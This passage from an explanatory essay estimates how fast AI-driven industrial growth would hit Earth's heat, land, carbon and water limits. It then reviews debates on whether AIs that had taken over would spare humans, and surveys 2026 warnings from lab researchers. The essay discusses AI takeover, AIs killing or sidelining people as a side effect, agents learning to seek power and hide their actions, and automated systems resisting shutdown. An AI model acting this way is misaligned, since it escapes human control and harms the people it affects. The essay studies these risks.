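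Balbi and Lingam get the same figure from energy use in 2022. It is tiny compared with the 2.7 watts per square meter of extra heating from greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

The next input is how much the surface warms for each extra watt per square meter. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square meter and eventually warms the surface by about 3°C, or roughly 0.8°C per watt. If waste heat has the same effect, then

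10°C ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 watts per square meter

12.5 × 5.1 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 watts, or 6,400 terawatts

That is 320 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about eight years. At 3 percent annual growth, it would take nearly two centuries.

Balbi and Lingam use a simpler model that implies only 0.3°C of warming per watt per square meter. It balances the heat reaching the surface against the heat leaving it, but omits feedbacks such as melting ice and the extra water vapor that warmer air holds. At that rate, a 10°C rise takes 33 watts per square meter, or 850 times present energy use. That is still fewer than ten doublings, because a climate response 2.7 times weaker adds only 1.4 doublings.

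The higher value is probably closer to the truth. Balbi and Lingam checked their model against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe. Their model gave a warming of 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C, which they consider good agreement. But in those simulations some of the heat could spread to cooler regions, which it couldn't do if industry heated the whole planet.

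The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds. The ranges for 6, 10 and 12°C come from the two values for warming per watt.

| Point reached | Extra heat (watts per square meter) | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C warmer | 7.5–20 | 190–510 | 7.6–9.0 |
| 10°C warmer | 12.5–33 | 320–850 | 8.3–9.7 |
| 12°C warmer | 15–40 | 380–1,000 | 8.6–10.0 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 24–50 | 610–1,300 | 9.3–10.3 |
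| Surface at the boiling point of water | about 520 | about 13,000 | 13.7 |

The last two rows adapt published calculations to today's energy use. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He meant this to show that extrapolating past growth is absurd, and did not expect the surface to get that hot.

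In a runaway greenhouse, warming puts so much water vapor into the air that the planet can no longer shed heat fast enough, and it keeps warming until the oceans are gone. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that Murphy's growth rate would cause a runaway greenhouse in about 300 years. Climate models disagree about whether triggering one takes 10 percent more sunlight or over 21 percent, mostly because they treat clouds differently, but the higher threshold is only about one doubling of energy use beyond the lower one.

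(Murphy gives present waste heat as 0.1 watts per square meter, which looks like a contradiction of the 0.04 above. He divides by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, which is a quarter of its surface. Dividing by the whole surface turns his figure, which is for the year 2000, into about 0.03.)

If industry grows 1 or 2 percent a year, it would make the Earth uninhabitable only in the distant future, and most published work treats the problem as a distant one. Balbi and Lingam, who were studying how long technological civilizations on other planets might last, found that growth of about 1 percent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly a thousand years. Reaching that point takes the same number of doublings at any growth rate, so the same physics applies to an industry that grows fifty times as fast.

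### What could delay the warming

The oceans would delay the warming. The published calculations assume that the temperature has stabilized, which is reasonable when growth takes centuries but not when it takes years. Warming the top 100 meters of the sea by one degree takes about 1.5 × 10^23 joules. If waste heat doubles every year, the warming does too, so by the time the planet has warmed by 10°C, it is warming by about 7°C a year. Heating the water that fast takes about 64 watts per square meter, on top of the 12.5 watts needed to keep the surface 10°C warmer. The total is about 1,900 times present energy use, or almost 11 doublings.

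The delay is about two and a half years, and would be somewhat longer if the deeper sea also absorbed heat. The delay would also hide the danger, because if industry stopped growing after a little over eight doublings but kept running, the sea would keep warming for decades until the surface was 10°C hotter.

Energy use may also grow more slowly than output. Abbot and Malani report that between 1965 and 2020 population grew by 1.54 percent a year and income per person by 1.73 percent, while energy use grew by 2.07 percent. If the ratio of energy growth to output growth stayed the same, eight doublings of energy use would take about 13 doublings of output. But energy use grew more slowly partly because machines became more efficient and partly because people spent more on services. The shift to services would help less in an economy that mostly makes steel, machines and more factories.

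It is also uncertain whether growth could continue for eight doublings at all, because Binder's figures become less reliable after the first few. He expects a slow start, with the first two doublings taking six years. If each later doubling took one year, energy use would reach 320 times its present level in about 12 years in total, instead of eight. If every doubling took three years, reaching that level would take 25 years.

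Forethought estimates that industry could increase world energy use by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The estimate does not address how much energy use people could live with. If the energy came from nuclear power, a 1,000-fold increase would add 39 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by at least 12°C.

### Which energy counts

An energy source adds to waste heat if its energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel or missed the Earth. Coal, oil, gas and uranium all do this, as would fusion, power beamed down from satellites, and sunlight redirected to the ground by mirrors in space. Wind, river and tidal power add little or no direct heat, because their energy was already moving around the planet and would have become heat anyway.

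Solar panels on the ground are a mixed case. The ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it and turns it into heat. A panel diverts some of this energy into electricity, which becomes heat later, somewhere else. It adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than what it covers and absorbs light that would have gone back to space. In Balbi and Lingam's formula,

added heat = power × (A − P) ÷ (1 − P)

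where A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and P is the share that the panel reflects. A perfectly black panel therefore adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, compared with a full watt for nuclear energy.

That figure is too favorable because it is based on a panel that converts all the light it absorbs into electricity, while real panels convert about 20 percent. If a black panel covers ground that reflects 30 percent of the light, every 100 watts of sunlight produces 20 watts of electricity and 30 watts of added heat, or 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A coal or nuclear plant releases about 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. On dark ground that reflects 10 percent of the light, the panel adds only half a watt per watt of electricity. A solar-powered industry would heat the planet more slowly than a nuclear-powered one, but it would need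 an enormous amount of land.

### Land and sunlight

About 120,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, which also gives the 20 percent figure for today's panels and a physical limit of about 70 percent for any solar device. Land makes up 29 percent of the surface. If panels covered all of it, they would produce

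120,000 × 0.29 × 0.20 = about 7,000 terawatts

or 350 times the energy people use now. An industry on the ground that ran entirely on today's kind of solar panels would run out of land after about eight and a half doublings, almost exactly when a nuclear-powered one would have produced enough heat for a 10°C rise.

People would lose their food well before that, as solar panels displaced farms. Deserts and other barren land make up roughly a fifth of all land, and crops and grazing animals now take up about a third. Panels on the barren land could support an industry 70 times as large as today's, after about six doublings. If industry then kept doubling every year, the panels would need two-fifths of all land after one year and four-fifths after two.

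These figures are rough. A watt of electricity does more work than a watt of heat from burning coal, so industry could be two or three times larger for the same area of panels. Better panels would use less land, and with panels at the 70 percent limit, land alone would last for nearly two more doublings. Floating panels could also go on the sea. Industry could avoid the loss of land by switching to nuclear power, but it could not avoid producing waste heat, so it would reach the heat limit instead.

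### Carbon dioxide

Greenhouse gases are by far the main cause of warming today, and at ordinary growth rates they would remain so for a long time. The air now contains about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If each doubling warms the surface by 3°C, a further 10°C of warming would take a tenfold increase, to about 4,300 parts per million. That would require adding roughly 8,000 billion metric tons of carbon to the air. If plants and oceans kept absorbing half of emissions, as they do now, industry would have to burn about 16,000 billion tons. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists 10,000 to 20,000 billion tons of carbon in the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits. There may therefore be enough coal, though people would not find most of it worth mining.

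Fossil fuels now release about 10 billion tons of carbon a year. If emissions grew by 3 percent a year, they would add up to enough carbon for a 10°C rise in 110 to 130 years, well before waste heat could cause the same warming. If they doubled every year, it would take nine to ten years, slightly longer than waste heat would take. The order changes because carbon dioxide accumulates, while waste heat soon escapes to space. Slow growth gives emissions decades to accumulate, but with annual doubling, about half of everything emitted since the growth began would date from the last 12 months.

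An industry that ran on coal would cause both kinds of warming at once. If it doubled every year, within seven to eight years it would have released enough heat and carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by 10°C. By the time its energy use reached 320 times the present level, it would also have burned most of the coal, and it would need nuclear power or energy from space to stay that large.

People would not run short of oxygen. Freitas calculates that burning a mass of sugar equal to the mass of all living things would use only 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the air. By the same chemistry, burning all the coal he lists would use at most about 5 percent, which would reduce available oxygen about as much as moving from sea level to a few hundred meters up.

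### Water and poisons

Industry takes roughly 800 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year, while the world's rivers carry about 40,000. If industry grew 50-fold and used water only as efficiently as it does now, it would need the entire flow. Local shortages would begin much earlier, because factories and farms compete for the same rivers. But industry can recycle water, desalinate seawater or use seawater directly for cooling, so cost limits its global water supply more than physical scarcity does.

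The table shows how many years industry would take to reach each limit if it kept using energy, land and water as described above. The warming rows show when industry would reach a level that would eventually warm the surface by 10°C. The warming itself would come later.

| Limit | Doubling every year | 3% annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industry needs the flow of all rivers | 6 | 130 |
| Solar panels fill all barren land | 6 | 140 |
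| Solar panels cover four-fifths of all land | 8 | 190 |
| Waste heat for a 10°C rise | 8–10 | 195–230 |
| Carbon dioxide for a 10°C rise | 9–10 | 110–130 |

Toxic pollution is missing from the table because nobody can calculate its limit from physics. How much mercury, acid or fine dust a factory releases depends on what it makes and how well it filters its exhaust. After six doublings, industry would be 64 times as large. If emissions per unit of output stayed the same, it would emit 64 times as much poison, which might well make the air and water deadly in many regions. If filters caught 99 percent of what now escapes, even this larger industry would emit less than today's. A machine-run industry would have the means to install such filters, but less reason to, because machines don't need clean air to breathe.

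Past forecasts of pollution and scarcity are also a reason for caution. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* modeled both. According to Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, the world economy collapses around 2030 in the report's business-as-usual scenario. Murphy thinks it is too early to call the model wrong, because the world hasn't clearly departed from the paths that lead to collapse this century. Abbot and Malani note that critics faulted the model for ignoring improvements in productivity, and that simpler models later did better. Such improvements can keep reducing the poison released per ton of steel, but they can't keep reducing the heat, because even a perfectly clean and efficient machine eventually turns the energy it uses into heat.

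### Very small machines

Forethought's last stage of industrial growth would bring the limits much closer together. Freitas estimated how fast microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living things could convert the whole biosphere. Ignoring heat, he found that a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory lead to enough copies to do it in about two hours. But building a kilogram of such machines releases about 100 megajoules of heat, so converting the biosphere without warming the planet by more than about 4°C would take around 20 months.

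Heat soon limits the machines' growth. In one of Freitas's examples, they must keep the Earth's average surface temperature at or below 27°C, about 12°C warmer than today. They reach that limit after converting only a thousandth of one percent of living matter, and converting the rest takes another 17 doublings over about seven months. Freitas saw this as good news because anyone watching for unusual heat would notice the machines early.

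In a reply to the paper, McCluskey objected that the machines could first cut plants and animals into pieces, which takes little energy, and leave the slower chemical work for later. They would destroy the living world before producing much heat. The same objection applies to ordinary factories. A limit on how fast industry can grow without overheating the planet is a poor measure of the harm it does as it grows. Freitas's machines would also keep working at temperatures that people could not survive.

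### Cooling the planet or leaving it

An AI that wanted a cool planet, or people who still had some control, could try to offset the heat, most obviously by blocking sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square meter, so a shade in space could cancel 12.5 watts by blocking about 5 percent of it. The shade would have to be nearly as large as Australia. After a little over four more doublings, industry's heat would equal the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the shade would have to block all the sunlight.

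Abbot and Malani conclude that blocking even all sunlight would barely postpone the limit. That is true if the limit is the boiling point. Sunlight would by then supply only about a third of the total heat, so removing it would leave room for only about half a doubling more of industrial heat. A shade could hold today's temperature through several doublings, though crops would fail as it blocked more light. Those doublings would take about a century at 3 percent annual growth, or about four years at one doubling a year.

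In an earlier book, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) put the planet's limit at about 1,000 terawatts, 50 times present use. This was the amount of heat he thought the present living world could absorb without serious disturbance, a stricter test than human survival. He rejected sunshades and giant heat pumps because they would damage plants and the climate. He calculated that removing every greenhouse gas from the air, which would also be disastrous for life, would raise the limit by a factor of 10 to 20 at most, or three to four doublings. Making industry ten times as energy-efficient would allow a little over three doublings.

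Moving industry into space avoids the problem, as Freitas, Murphy's critics and Balbi and Lingam all recognize. A factory in orbit sheds its heat into space and takes no farmland, and most of the Sun's energy never comes near the Earth. This is the best physical reason to think an enormous industry and a livable planet could coexist. But enough solar collectors around the Sun would block its light and leave the Earth dark and frozen.

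Timing is the other difficulty. Suppose industry in space starts at a millionth of the size of industry on Earth and doubles every six months, while industry on Earth doubles every year. Industry in space would take 20 years to catch up. About ten years before then, industry on Earth would have passed the level that leads to a 10°C rise, even on the lower estimate of warming per watt. Expansion into space would therefore protect people only if growth on the ground slowed or stopped in the meantime, and physics does not determine whether an AI would choose to stop it.

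## Whether a machine-run economy would leave people a place to live

An AI that could cover the Earth with factories could also stop before the planet became unlivable, or do most of its building in space. Researchers who worry about AI have argued for years over whether it would do either. Both sides in the best-known exchanges accept that an AI with no concern at all for humans would probably kill them, and that a very powerful AI could keep humans alive with a small share of its resources. They disagree about whether it would set aside that share.

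### Extinction as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would burn the biosphere if this yielded more energy than it took to collect. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Plants and animals are full of chemical energy, which would help with almost any large project. The AI could take this energy as well as the Sun's, so having the Sun's far larger supply would not give it a reason to spare the living world.

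Soares says from memory that burning a square meter of biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. This is about right for land. Living things hold around 550 billion tons of carbon, and burning all of it would release roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. An industry large enough to warm the planet by 10°C would use that much in five weeks. Because living things would supply so little of its energy, people would more likely die from what the industry did to their surroundings than from being used as fuel.

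Soares also mentions that solar collectors around the Sun would freeze the Earth. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them could be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the essay disputed this, arguing that even several AI guards per person would not use much energy compared with the human bodies they watched.

Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by pointing to horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and trucks took over their work. Horses that are no longer needed for work survive because some people enjoy having them around.

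Yudkowsky addresses a different hope, that the solar system is so big that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which he wrote in 2024, he starts from the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth. This is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

π × (6.4 × 10^6 meters)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10^11 meters)²) = 4.5 × 10^−10

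That is one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault then owned is about $77. He could easily spare that, but he would send it to you only if he wanted to.

People might not be able to secure their sunlight by trading for it. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even a country that is worse at making everything can trade to mutual benefit. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labor one country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. The stronger country would gain more by taking the weaker one's land if it could produce more there than the weaker one has to sell.

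A human body runs on about 100 watts. Forethought assumes that a humanoid robot would use the same amount of power, and a robot needs no farmland, so an AI that could use either would have little economic reason to keep the person.

### The price of sparing people

In a long reply beneath Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that an AI developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people. Like Selsam, he thought the by-products of rapid industry were a more plausible cause of death than solar collectors around the Sun. But he estimated that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone.

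A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would willingly spend much more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI would need only a similarly weak interest in people to spare them.

Keeping the Earth livable would mainly slow an AI down. Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and he expects the AI to lose well under a billionth of the resources it would ever reach.

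A month looks too short if industry grows at the pace Binder calculated. Suppose an AI stops building on the ground four doublings early, and so has only a sixteenth of the factories with which to start an industry in space. The industry in space then needs at most four extra doublings to reach any given size:

longest delay = 4 × doubling time in space

If industry in space doubles every week, the delay is at most four weeks, which matches the two estimates. If it doubles once a year, the delay could be as long as four years.

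An AI with very long-range goals would lose very little by waiting even four years. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach. If the reachable part shrinks over roughly 14 billion years, the present age of the universe, then a four-year delay loses about 0.3 billionths of it. But the same delay could matter far more to an AI with much more limited goals.

| What the AI values | Loss from a one-month delay | Loss from a four-year delay |
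|---|---|---|
| Everything it could ever reach | 6 parts in a trillion | 300 parts in a trillion |
| All future output, discounted at 5% a year | 0.4% | 18% |
| Output on a fixed date, with yearly doubling | 6% | 94% |

(The time scale, discount rate and doubling time are only illustrative.)

The argument that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people works best for an AI that wants to fill the universe and can wait. The models Selsam has in mind got their tendencies from managing engineering projects, which have deadlines. A model that wanted as many factories as possible within ten years would give up much more by sparing people. Greenblatt acknowledges the problem of impatience, but adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with people.

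Competition could also increase what AI systems lose by leaving people a place to live. AI systems as a whole would lose almost nothing by arriving a few days late, but Christiano notes that one of them could lose most of its share if a rival got there first. When he wrote the comment, he thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

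### Would slight concern be enough?

Yudkowsky argues that even if sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, an AI that was slightly generous at random would almost certainly give humanity nothing, because it could use those resources for too many other things. Arnault would run out of money before he had given away three billion $77 gifts at random, and Yudkowsky says the number of possible gifts is much larger than that.

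Christiano doesn't think the generosity would be random. People built the AI, have dealt with it, and were once important actors in its world, so there are many ways it could end up caring about them slightly. This seems right as far as it goes, because language models learn from text written by people and mostly about people. Any leftover concern is therefore far more likely to be for humanity than for something picked at random from everything possible.

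Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then alter it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. Similarly, an AI that valued human approval might prefer simulated people who approve of everything.

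The AI might also keep people alive in exchange for something from another party. That party could be aliens it expects to meet, or a partner in "acausal trade", in which parties that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Christiano and Greenblatt give such possibilities some weight. Soares finds most of them implausible, though he allows that an AI might save records of human brains and sell them to aliens. No one can check any of this, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

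Greenblatt turns the whole dispute into numbers, in notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. He supposes that misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would fail. It could fail because the AIs were impatient or racing one another, or because they never got around to such a small priority, as human organizations often don't. That gives

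0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He then allows for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, which brings his estimate of the chance of avoiding mass death from industry to about 75 percent. He estimates the chances for other causes of death the same way.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
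| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure | 5% |

If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22 percent. Greenblatt rounds this to about 25 percent and expects around half of all living people to die on average. Christiano also wrote in September 2026 that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*.

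By Greenblatt's figures, industrial growth is therefore the most likely cause of extinction, which supports Selsam's focus on it. But by the same figures, the chance of extinction is well below 50% even after a takeover, whereas Selsam thinks an unconstrained model would "probably" destroy humanity.

The result depends almost entirely on the 85 percent estimate that the AIs would care at least slightly about people. A commenter on the notes put that chance at 10 to 15 percent, arguing that an alignment effort good enough to make AIs really care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. This would lower the result of the calculation's first step from 68 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. The argument is fair for deep and accurate concern, but an AI that took over could still have a cruder kind, as conquerors have seldom wanted everyone in a conquered country dead.

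An AI that cared slightly about humans might also save them without saving the planet. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans in a shelter, or could scan their brains and run them as software. Running people as software might take only a trillionth of its resources. A shelter would take more, and keeping the Earth livable would take more still. At 100 watts per person, the whole population needs 0.8 terawatts of food energy, an eight-thousandth of what an industry uses by the time it can warm the Earth by 10°C, whereas keeping the Earth livable would mean giving up all further growth on the Earth's surface. Selsam's prediction of an inhospitable planet could therefore come true even if an AI spared everyone.

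### Species that lost their habitat

Daniel Kokotajlo made a version of the side-effect argument on Channel 4 in September 2026, a few days before Selsam published his statement. He compared humanity's prospects to those of species that lost their habitat to human building, and warned that AI could reshape the world without human control and keep people as a protected curiosity. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reported the remarks, but its headline presents this possibility as a prediction.

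The harm to people would come about much as harm to frogs does when builders drain a marsh. The builders seldom have anything against the frogs. They want the land, and the frogs cannot stop them or pay them to build elsewhere. Builders did not have to be cruel or even unusually selfish for this damage to add up over a whole continent.

But people do protect some species, at considerable expense, and humanity would survive if AIs treated it half as well as people treat pandas. Governments have given some kind of protection to about a sixth of the world's land, far more than the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss.

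The history of conservation is less reassuring in detail. Many reserves are on mountains, deserts and ice that farmers did not want. An AI with factories throughout the solar system might have just as little use for Earth, but in the early years of an industrial explosion nearly all its factories would be here, and it would value the planet more than anywhere else. People also began protecting land on a large scale only after they had cleared much of it, and an industry that doubled every year would leave little time to change course. Finally, people protect nature partly because they need it to keep rivers clean and pollinate crops, whereas machines can do without either.

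An AI that kept humans only for study could also preserve the species while nearly everyone died. A research population of 10,000 people would be enough to keep humanity from extinction for a long time, but it would include only about one in every 800,000 people now alive.

People have one large advantage over the frogs, which had no part in designing the builders. Developers can still influence the goals of AI systems, and the systems learn human ideas about conservation. Kokotajlo's own group has nevertheless published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a harsher ending. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, superintelligent systems in the scenario push people to the margins and exterminate them by the mid-2030s because people have become inconvenient.

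### An economy that no longer needs people

People could also lose their habitat without any AI taking over. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how, telling several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI technology although no single person or machine is the cause.

One of them is about what he calls a production web. Companies adopt AI tools that help to manage them, and those that automate most outperform those that keep people in charge. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. Some mine materials, others generate electricity or make machine parts, and together they come to need nothing from any company outside the web. By the time people are certain that these companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on them for daily life and can't stop them. The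 companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. (Oxygen is the least likely of these to run out.)

Critch calls a process agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter which agents carry out which parts of it. His examples include wars and economies. In an economy, if one company declines to buy a valley full of farms, another will buy it.

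Competition would drive out careful companies fairly slowly. If sparing farms and rivers made a company grow a tenth more slowly than a careless rival of the same starting size, the careful company would be half as big after the rival had doubled ten times. If care slowed its growth by half, it would be a thirty-second of the rival's size. Companies could therefore take precautions that slow growth only slightly and still survive for as long as an industrial explosion lasts. But their survival would do little for the climate. If half the world's industry stopped growing and the other half kept doubling every year, the growing half alone would reach the heat limit only about a year later than if both halves had kept growing.

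A machine-run economy could displace farming without anyone breaking the law. A hectare of wheat yields food energy at an average rate of about 1.6 kilowatts, while a hectare of today's solar panels could produce over 400 kilowatts of electricity. A company that runs on electricity could therefore outbid any farmer for the land and still make a profit. Each sale would benefit the farmer who sells but leave everyone who buys bread a little worse off, and the effect would grow with each sale.

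People would also matter less as customers. If Americans' consumption stayed the same while the economy doubled eight times, their share of output would fall from about four-fifths to about 0.3 percent. They would be no poorer than today, but companies would have almost no commercial reason to consider what they wanted. This assumes that people get none of the growth. If they owned the companies and collected the profits, their share could stay high.

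In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies to economies, governments and cultures. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well partly because they could not work without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could gradually replace people in each of these roles, removing the pressure that kept the institutions responsive. The losses reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the state, and a weakened public finds it harder to regulate them. This could happen without AI systems conspiring or rebelling. Hindustan Times describes a similar fear, which some researchers call enfeeblement, that people will hand over control until they no longer understand what is happening to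 them.

### Whether owners, voters and governments would step in

An obvious objection is that automated companies would still have owners. A company can be fully automated, trade with other automated companies, and grow as fast as they do while still doing what its shareholders want. Shareholders want food and a tolerable climate like everyone else, and it is hard to say when such a company would start using its resources against them.

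This is a strong objection if the AI systems running the companies are aligned with their owners. A large part of Critch's story then depends on a more familiar problem, which is that each owner keeps the whole profit from another power station but shares the heat with eight billion people. All the owners may therefore keep building even though all would prefer a limit. Aligned AIs could make such a limit easier to negotiate and enforce, but they would do less for people without shares, who would depend on taxes and the owners' goodwill.

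Voters could tax the companies and pass laws to protect land and water. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes are effective partly because people can also strike, refuse to pay taxes or refuse to fight. A government that got its money from automated companies and its security from machines could ignore the public with little risk. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, since many of their governments need little tax revenue from citizens and give them little say. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it was already a well-established one, which suggests that the institutions a country has before automation may matter a great deal.

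Laws would have to apply worldwide, because heat does not stay in the country that produces it. Governments managed this once, in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Only a small number of companies made those chemicals, and substitutes existed. Governments have done much worse with carbon dioxide, which comes from almost every industry. Waste heat comes from every industry and has no substitute.

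Governments would also need to act fast. Once there is enough waste heat to eventually warm the planet by 1°C, only 3.3 more doublings would produce enough to warm it by 10°C. At Binder's fastest rates, governments would have about three years to respond to the first, worrying level before reaching the second, disastrous one. At his slower rates, for an economy that still serves people, they would have seven to ten years. That is short for climate diplomacy but long enough to pass and enforce national laws.

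### How this differs from Selsam's scenario

Selsam's argument in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* depends on a model that has unintended goals and realizes that people can no longer stop it. Critch's production web scenario requires neither condition, because every company in it might be doing roughly what its owners asked. Someone who rejects Selsam's premise about how models behave could still find Critch's scenario plausible.

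The two dangers also call for different defenses. A perfect test for misaligned models would greatly reduce the risk Selsam describes, but every model in a production web could pass it, since the harm comes from what the companies do together. Property rights, taxes and limits on land use could restrain the web for as long as courts can enforce them, but they would not stop a model that had already overpowered the courts.

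A gradual loss of human influence could end in a takeover. If people let an automated economy grow for years and then tried to close its factories, the systems running them might resist.

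## The other researchers' warnings, and what surveys of experts say

Over nine days, several people who had built or studied AI models at frontier labs warned that AI might kill everyone or escape human control. Selsam published his statement at the end of that period. Some of the others were far more senior than he was, and two gave probabilities. How credible their warnings are depends on what they are in a position to know, what they stand to gain, and whether they reached their views independently.

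### The warnings from July to mid-September

Lab employees had already made a joint appeal in July in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories on 28 July and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The list starts with chief scientists and includes Amodei, but it also includes recruiters and salespeople. Signing meant agreeing with a shared text, so the list doesn't show how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is.

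The September warnings began on the 6th with an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wanted people to remain in control of the future and feared that unchecked progress would leave them behind, but he didn't estimate how likely that was. He also wrote that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier.

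Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's view that Anthropic is racing to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible lab.

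Coxon's post reached well over 100 million views, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

On 9 September OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the board of its nonprofit foundation (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

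He argued that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Six months after that, the field could have made more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He also warned that labs train their agents to maximize reward, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If superintelligence arrived without much better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently.

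Other lab researchers gave warnings within days of Selsam's statement. The Irish Times reports that Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down, and that Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind was worried that AI "will kill us all". Josh Engels wrote on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's safety team three weeks earlier for METR, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Bilal Chughtai announced his departure from Google DeepMind on 14 September, the day Selsam's statement appeared. Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* quotes his fear of the "permanent disempowerment or death of humanity". But Chughtai was optimistic that people could navigate AI safely if companies stopped racing. He now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety, according to Wu (2026), in *AI may 'kill us all', says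 Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*.

| Person | Stayed or left | Outcome feared | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Stayed at OpenAI | People lose control of the future | None given |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic and the industry | Everyone dies by 2030 | "Could" |
| Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | Everyone dies | Over 10% in ten years |
| Christiano | Joined OpenAI's nonprofit board | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
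| Kirsch | Stayed at Google DeepMind | Everyone dies | None given |
| Chughtai | Left Google DeepMind for a nonprofit | Permanent disempowerment or death of humanity | None given |
| Selsam | Wrote as an OpenAI employee | Humanity destroyed, perhaps by runaway industrialization | "Probably", if models escape human constraint |

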